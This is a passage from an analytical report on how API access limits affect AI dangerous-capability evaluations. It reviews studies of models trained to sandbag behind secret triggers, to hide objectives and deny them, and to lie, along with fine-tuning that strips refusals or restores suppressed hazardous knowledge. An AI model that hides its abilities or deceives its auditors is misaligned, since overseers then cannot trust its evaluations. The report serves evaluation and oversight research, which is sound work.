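California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires disclosure and doesn't oblige developers to give anyone access to a model. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers their use of outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must report how far outside assessors were involved. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

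Charnock and colleagues also list Illinois' SB 315 (2026) among the regulatory requirements for outside scrutiny. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. An auditor could confirm that a company followed its own framework without running any capture-the-flag tasks, so the audit may do little to reduce false negatives.

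No US federal statute gives independent evaluators a right to test AI models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as fulfilling commitments under the White House Accord. Those commitments don't entitle outside groups to access. After METR's report on Anthropic, some people in the field called for new regulation of AI that builds more powerful AI. Until such proposals become law, an evaluator in the United States who wants a helpful-only model or a month of testing needs the company's consent.

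## Judging whether a result understates the risk

As long as providers can refuse further access, many published results will come from tests run under their limits, and readers will have to decide how far to trust the low scores. The argument that a low score understates the risk has three premises:

1. The API's limits lowered the score.
2. Someone who could cause harm doesn't face the same limits.
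3. The evaluator hasn't corrected for the difference.

If all three premises are true, that person could do more with the model than the score suggests. Evaluators have to check the premises separately for each limit and each type of task, because the answers can differ. For example, refusals might hide a great deal of skill in biology and none in hacking.

### Experiments with different levels of access

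The best evidence for the first premise comes from experiments in which people examined the same models with different tools.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and asked four teams to find the objective. Three succeeded. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the fourth, which had only API access, failed. The successful teams could use both the model's weights and its training data, so it's unclear from this result which of the two made the difference.

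Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that they could repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary chat, one of the ten was correct in 35.5% of runs. Three tools worked much better when a second AI model wrote a wide range of prompts for them:

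| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Prefilling the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Making the model continue raw text, without the chat format | 58.0% |

Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than these three. Researchers usually class all three as black-box tools because they involve only text. But customers can't prefill answers on Anthropic's newest models, and an ordinary chat API applies the chat format itself. An evaluator with "black-box access" may therefore have none of the tools that worked best. On the models that were hardest to audit, though, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

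Detecting sandbagging is closer to measuring a dangerous capability than finding other hidden behaviours is. AISI and its partners studied sandbagging in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), for which one team prepared five models. Two of them hid some of their ability unless the prompt contained a secret trigger, a method that *The Elicitation Game* also used. For example, one model did badly on capture-the-flag tasks when the scaffold described its tools with the usual four-space indentation, but did better with two-space indentation.

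A second team had to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. In 160 hours, without permission to train the models, it judged only one correctly and recommended one of the two sandbaggers as the only model fit to deploy. With another 80 hours and permission to train, it judged two correctly, which is still worse than chance.

Training worked much better for recovering hidden abilities than for identifying the sandbagging models. One correct worked example of a task restored all the performance a model had been hiding on it. The team ran out of time to try this on the capture-the-flag tasks, but the researchers confirmed it afterwards. An evaluator without fine-tuning access can't use this method. The result may also overstate how well the method works, because a model trained to respond to a trigger could be easier to unlock than one that sandbags on its own.

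*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) compared prompting with fine-tuning on 65 versions of a small Llama model, each trained to forget hazardous biology. The better of two types of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompting method on 64 of the 65 versions. It recovered at least as much as a confidential prompting method from AISI on 60.

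One of these versions scored 26% on a multiple-choice test, about the same as guessing. The best prompts raised the score to 28%, and the best form of tampering raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%. An evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But all 65 versions came from one model with 8 billion parameters, and companies may suppress knowledge differently in much larger models.

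### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI ran a more realistic test before it released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one copy of the larger gpt-oss model to be as good as possible at hazardous biology and another at hacking.

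The extra access made a large difference on one biology test. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer them. After training, it beat the expert baseline of about 20%. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, so an evaluator with a helpful-only model and a browsing tool could probably have found most of it without fine-tuning.

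The extra access made almost no difference in hacking. Training on 264 capture-the-flag challenges improved the score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no other method the researchers tried added more than four percentage points. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals could not help. It failed for more general reasons, such as misjudging how long commands would take and abandoning good ideas too early.

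OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that even the trained versions did not reach its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI was judging its own product, but it used its best training methods, which few attackers could match.

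Deeper access seems to reveal a lot when something is suppressing an ability the model already has, and little when the model lacks the ability. An evaluator who sees a low score usually doesn't know which is the case. The gpt-oss result is more than a year old, and the studies of token budgets showed that today's agents make better use of extra resources. Fine-tuning may therefore add more to a hacking score now than it did then.

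### Whether more queries can replace deeper access

If a provider won't grant deeper access, an evaluator might hope to make up for it with more queries. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested in November 2026 when this kind of exchange works. They treated an audit as a prediction problem. A small neural network, called a probe, receives whatever the auditor can obtain from the model and predicts the answer to the audit question. The researchers trained and tested probes with many combinations of three resources:

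- Access began with the model's output alone. The next level added the scores or log-probabilities behind the output, and further levels added the model's hidden layers one at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output.
- Data meant the number of queries or transcripts.
- Compute meant the number of parameters in the probe. It had nothing to do with how many tokens the model could use.

They ran each combination 64 times and drew lines connecting the combinations that performed equally well, like contour lines on a map. If a line runs from "little access, many queries" to "much access, few queries", the auditor can trade one for the other.

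| | Fairness | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit question | How differently does the model treat two groups on average? | Did the developer report the model's answer to a different input? | Is the model's reply a lie? |
| Models | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Queries or transcripts | 4 to 100 | 1 to 1,400 | 100 to 3,000 |
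| Parameters in the probe | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| What helped most | Queries and a larger probe | Access | The first hidden layer |

On the fairness task, with a reasonably large probe, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while full access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, and the auditor can already see those outputs without full access.

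On the second task, no number of queries could replace access to more than the model's yes-or-no prediction. Goyal and colleagues measured success as the chance that the probe would score a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Probes with access to only the prediction stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their other resources. The raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.

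Lie detection fell in between. The probes averaged 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, so thirty times as much data didn't quite make up for the missing layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer they reached 0.98, and further layers added almost nothing. Mistral was the exception among the four models, because extra transcripts could replace its hidden layers.

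These scores were for the kind of lie used to train the probes. On new kinds of lies, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and more transcripts often made the result slightly worse. The probes had probably learned features of one situation, such as an instruction to deceive, that didn't carry over to others.

None of the three tasks measures a dangerous capability, so nobody can use the study's numbers to convert log-probabilities into hacking attempts. The grid also leaves out fine-tuning, helpful-only models and token budgets, which have had some of the largest effects on capability tests. For each limit, evaluators can still ask whether the outputs already contain the information they need. If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts, more attempts will eventually reveal the capability, but they will reveal nothing if a classifier blocks every one.

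### Who escapes the limits

The second premise depends on whom the evaluator is worried about:

| Person | Refusals | Settings and training | Tokens and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | The same, but the person can keep rewording a request | The same | As much as they can pay for, over months |
| Verified customer | Fewer, for approved work | Mostly the same | Often an organisation's budget |
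| Company employee | None, if they can use an internal version without safeguards | Whatever their job allows | The company's own computers |
| Thief of the weights | None after retraining | Full control | Limited only by the thief's computers |
| Later user of an open-weight model | None after retraining | Full control | Cheaper each year |

Theft of model weights is uncommon, but evaluators can't dismiss it. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart cited expert opinion that a determined state could steal a frontier model's weights.

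The scenario in the last row of the table requires no theft. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing whether safeguards survive tampering. If a limited test in June misses a closed model's ability to find a certain type of software flaw, anyone might be able to download a model with the same ability by the following spring and remove its refusals. Defenders would then have lost most of a year's warning because of the false negative.

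Evaluators can test the open model directly once it is released, but by then nobody can recall the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests with harmful fine-tuning as a necessary step before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### Testing what most attackers can do

The strongest reply to the argument is that most attackers use the public product and meet the same refusals and settings as the evaluator, so a public-API test measures the risk that matters. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, assumes an attacker of this kind, who has general scientific knowledge but no laboratory or expertise in the field, and who can query a commercial API as often as they like.

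The second part of the reply is that people skilled enough to steal a model's weights may not need the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that sophisticated attackers might find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend months drawing abilities out of an AI system.

This is a good case for treating a careful public-API test as the main evidence about amateurs. It fails in three situations, however.

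A few attackers can account for most of the expected harm. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with the model, and one group that has stolen the weights has a 5% chance. The customers together have about a 1% chance, which is only about a sixth of the total risk even though they are nearly all of the attackers.

The second is when the evaluator has less time or money than the customers in question, even though both use the same API.

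The third case is when the model can do something that skilled attackers can't, or can do it at a scale they couldn't manage. Barnett and Thiergart think such attackers would then have good reason to invest in elicitation. A state with excellent hackers might still want a model that could attack 10,000 networks at once.

### Whether the evaluator has corrected for a limit

Evaluators can do the most about the third premise. The most direct correction is to remove the limit for some of the tasks and check whether the score changes.

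Some evaluators can do more than any likely attacker could. Che and colleagues compare this to building a structure that can carry several times its expected load. If a model still fails a task after a skilled team has removed its refusals and trained it on that task, a less skilled attacker will probably fail too. The third premise is then false for that attacker, though it may still be true for a state with better methods or more money.

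Fine-tuning can miss capabilities because an evaluator can train a model only on skills that someone can demonstrate. As Barnett and Thiergart note, nobody has examples of a type of software flaw that humans haven't discovered yet, so training can't reliably bring out a model's ability to find one.

### When a test overstates the risk

Evaluators can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. For instance, if the safeguards work, a score from a helpful-only model overstates what an ordinary customer could get from the model, so a report should also give the score with the safeguards on where possible.

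Training can teach a model new skills as well as reveal hidden ones. The model that sandbagged (hid its skill) on capture-the-flag tasks improved by 13 percentage points when the researchers supplied the secret trigger, but by about 35 points when they trained it on one worked example. Most of the gain from training was therefore not hidden ability that the trigger could unlock. In the same study, training brought most of the models close to a perfect score at noughts and crosses, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example.

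Hints can also inflate a score. Every model that Wallace and colleagues tested scored zero on their simulated networks until they gave it hints. A success with hints shows that the model could help someone who already knows roughly how the attack should go, but not that it could plan the attack. Feedback on wrong answers can have the same effect.

Testing with expert questions can overstate the attacker's skill. *FUSE* assumes an attacker without expertise but takes its prompts from collections that experts compiled, and a real novice might not know what to ask.

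A practice target is often easier than a real one. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional capture-the-flag challenges. An attacker searching published code on their own computer could make that many attempts unnoticed, but on a company's live network, the first few dozen might alert the security team.

Searching for the best settings can produce a high score by luck. Suppose an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on 100 tasks, and each scaffold gives the model a 40% chance of solving each task. The best of the ten will score about 47 or 48% on average, although none is better than the others. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the scaffold on half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half.

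More access can also make evaluators less likely to overestimate a model. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with more time and information can repeat surprising results and interpret them correctly.

### What 40 solved tasks out of 100 mean

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 hacking tasks once. It solves 40, reaches the token cap on 20, and submits a wrong answer or gives up on 30. The provider's classifier blocks the other 10.

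If the model didn't cheat, it can solve at least 40 of these tasks, even if it fails some of them in later runs.

If the agent had solved all 20 capped tasks and all 10 refused ones, the total would have been 70. It could be higher still, because one attempt at each of the 30 ordinary failures doesn't show that the model can't solve them. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each of them on any attempt, ten more attempts at each would solve about 20 of the 30, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ is 65%. A better scaffold or fine-tuning might let the model solve others. Accounting for the token cap and the refusals therefore gives a range of 40 to 70, which widens to 40 to 100 when everything an attacker might try is included.

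Each capped or refused task that the evaluator settles narrows the first range by one point, whatever the outcome. A success raises the floor, and a failure within the new limits lowers the ceiling. The 20 capped tasks therefore offer twice as much as the 10 refused ones, and the evaluator can rerun them without asking anyone's permission. The results might look like this:

| Step | Solved | Still capped or refused | Failed within the limits | Range |
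|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40–70 |
| Rerun the 20 capped tasks with four times the budget | 48 | 14 | 38 | 48–62 |
| Rerun the 10 refused tasks on a helpful-only model | 54 | 4 | 42 | 54–58 |

In the first set of reruns, the agent solves 8 tasks, fails 8 and reaches the larger cap on 4. In the second, it solves 6 and fails 4. The minimum number of tasks an attacker could solve now depends on their access. Someone with the larger budget and no refusals could solve at least 54, but the evaluator has shown only that a customer whom the classifier still blocks could solve at least 48.

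Evaluators can choose what to rerun by what the tasks test as well as by how many there are. If the 10 refused tasks all involve writing exploits and the 20 capped ones involve searching for flaws, the refused tasks may be more informative about the danger. An evaluator who can get a helpful-only model for just one day should start with them.

Most of the uncertainty in the wider range comes from the original 30 failures, and rerunning a small random sample of them can reduce it. Suppose the evaluator reruns 10 of the 30, chosen at random, with a much better scaffold and the agent solves none of them. If 7 of the 30 had been solvable that way, a random sample of 10 would have missed all 7 less than 4% of the time. The evaluator can therefore be about 95% confident that the scaffold would solve no more than 6 of the 30. This reduces the possible gain from 30 points to 6, but only for that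 scaffold and that number of attempts, so a different improvement would need its own sample.

### The limits side by side

The sizes below come from particular studies and worked examples, so they are only a guide to what an evaluator might find on other tasks.

| Limit | Direction of error | Likely size | Correction | Whose ability the test misjudges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature | Too low | Up to half the best success rate if the default is in the efficient range; unknown for long attacks | At least twice as many attempts | People with the weights |
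| Hidden reasoning and no prefill | Usually too low | Unknown; greatest if the model sandbags | Raw reasoning, a helpful-only model | Company staff, people with the weights |
| Full context window or compaction | Too low | Depends on the task | Several compaction thresholds, a searchable log | Customers with better scaffolds |
| Shrunken images | Too low | Large only if the answer depends on a small detail | Overlapping tiles | Customers who crop their photographs |
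| Token cap | Too low | In AISI's example, 5% success with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million | Larger budgets, a curve of score against budget | Anyone with more money |
| Rate limits and prices | Too low for rare successes | With a 0.5% success rate, ten attempts have a 5% chance of a success and 1,000 have over 99% | More attempts at fewer tasks | Rich customers, users of stolen keys |
| Refusals | Too low if they count as failures, either way if the evaluator drops them | Up to the share of tasks refused | Helpful-only model, verified access | Verified customers, people who evade the classifiers, people with the weights |
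| Fallback or a substituted model | Either way | Depends on the other model | Fallback off, a log of model names | Everyone who uses the intended model |
| No fine-tuning | Too low | Almost nothing for gpt-oss on hacking, 38 points for one model with suppressed biology knowledge | Fine-tuning access, or the company's own results | People with the weights, users of open models |
| A few days of access | Too low | Unknown | A second test after release | Anyone with more time |
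| Hints or training that teach the task | Too high | About 22 points for the model that hid its hacking skill | A run without the help | Ordinary customers |

Several of these errors can affect the same task, so adding up their sizes would count some failures twice. For example, a refused task might also have reached the token cap.

### What a report should disclose

Readers can apply the three premises only if they know how the evaluator ran the test. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed "audit cards", a standard format for reporting evaluations that includes the level and type of access. For a test of dangerous capabilities through an API, a card should contain at least:

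- the kind of attacker that the test represents, including their skill, money and time
- the exact model version, the dates of the test and the route to the model, along with any safeguards that the provider had switched off
- the number of attempts and all the settings, from the token cap to the temperature
- separate counts of solved, failed, capped and refused tasks, with the range of scores they leave open
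- the limits that the evaluator tried to correct for, and how much the score changed
- any hints, feedback, training or special access that a real attacker wouldn't have
- the access that the evaluator requested and didn't get, and anything that the provider removed from the report
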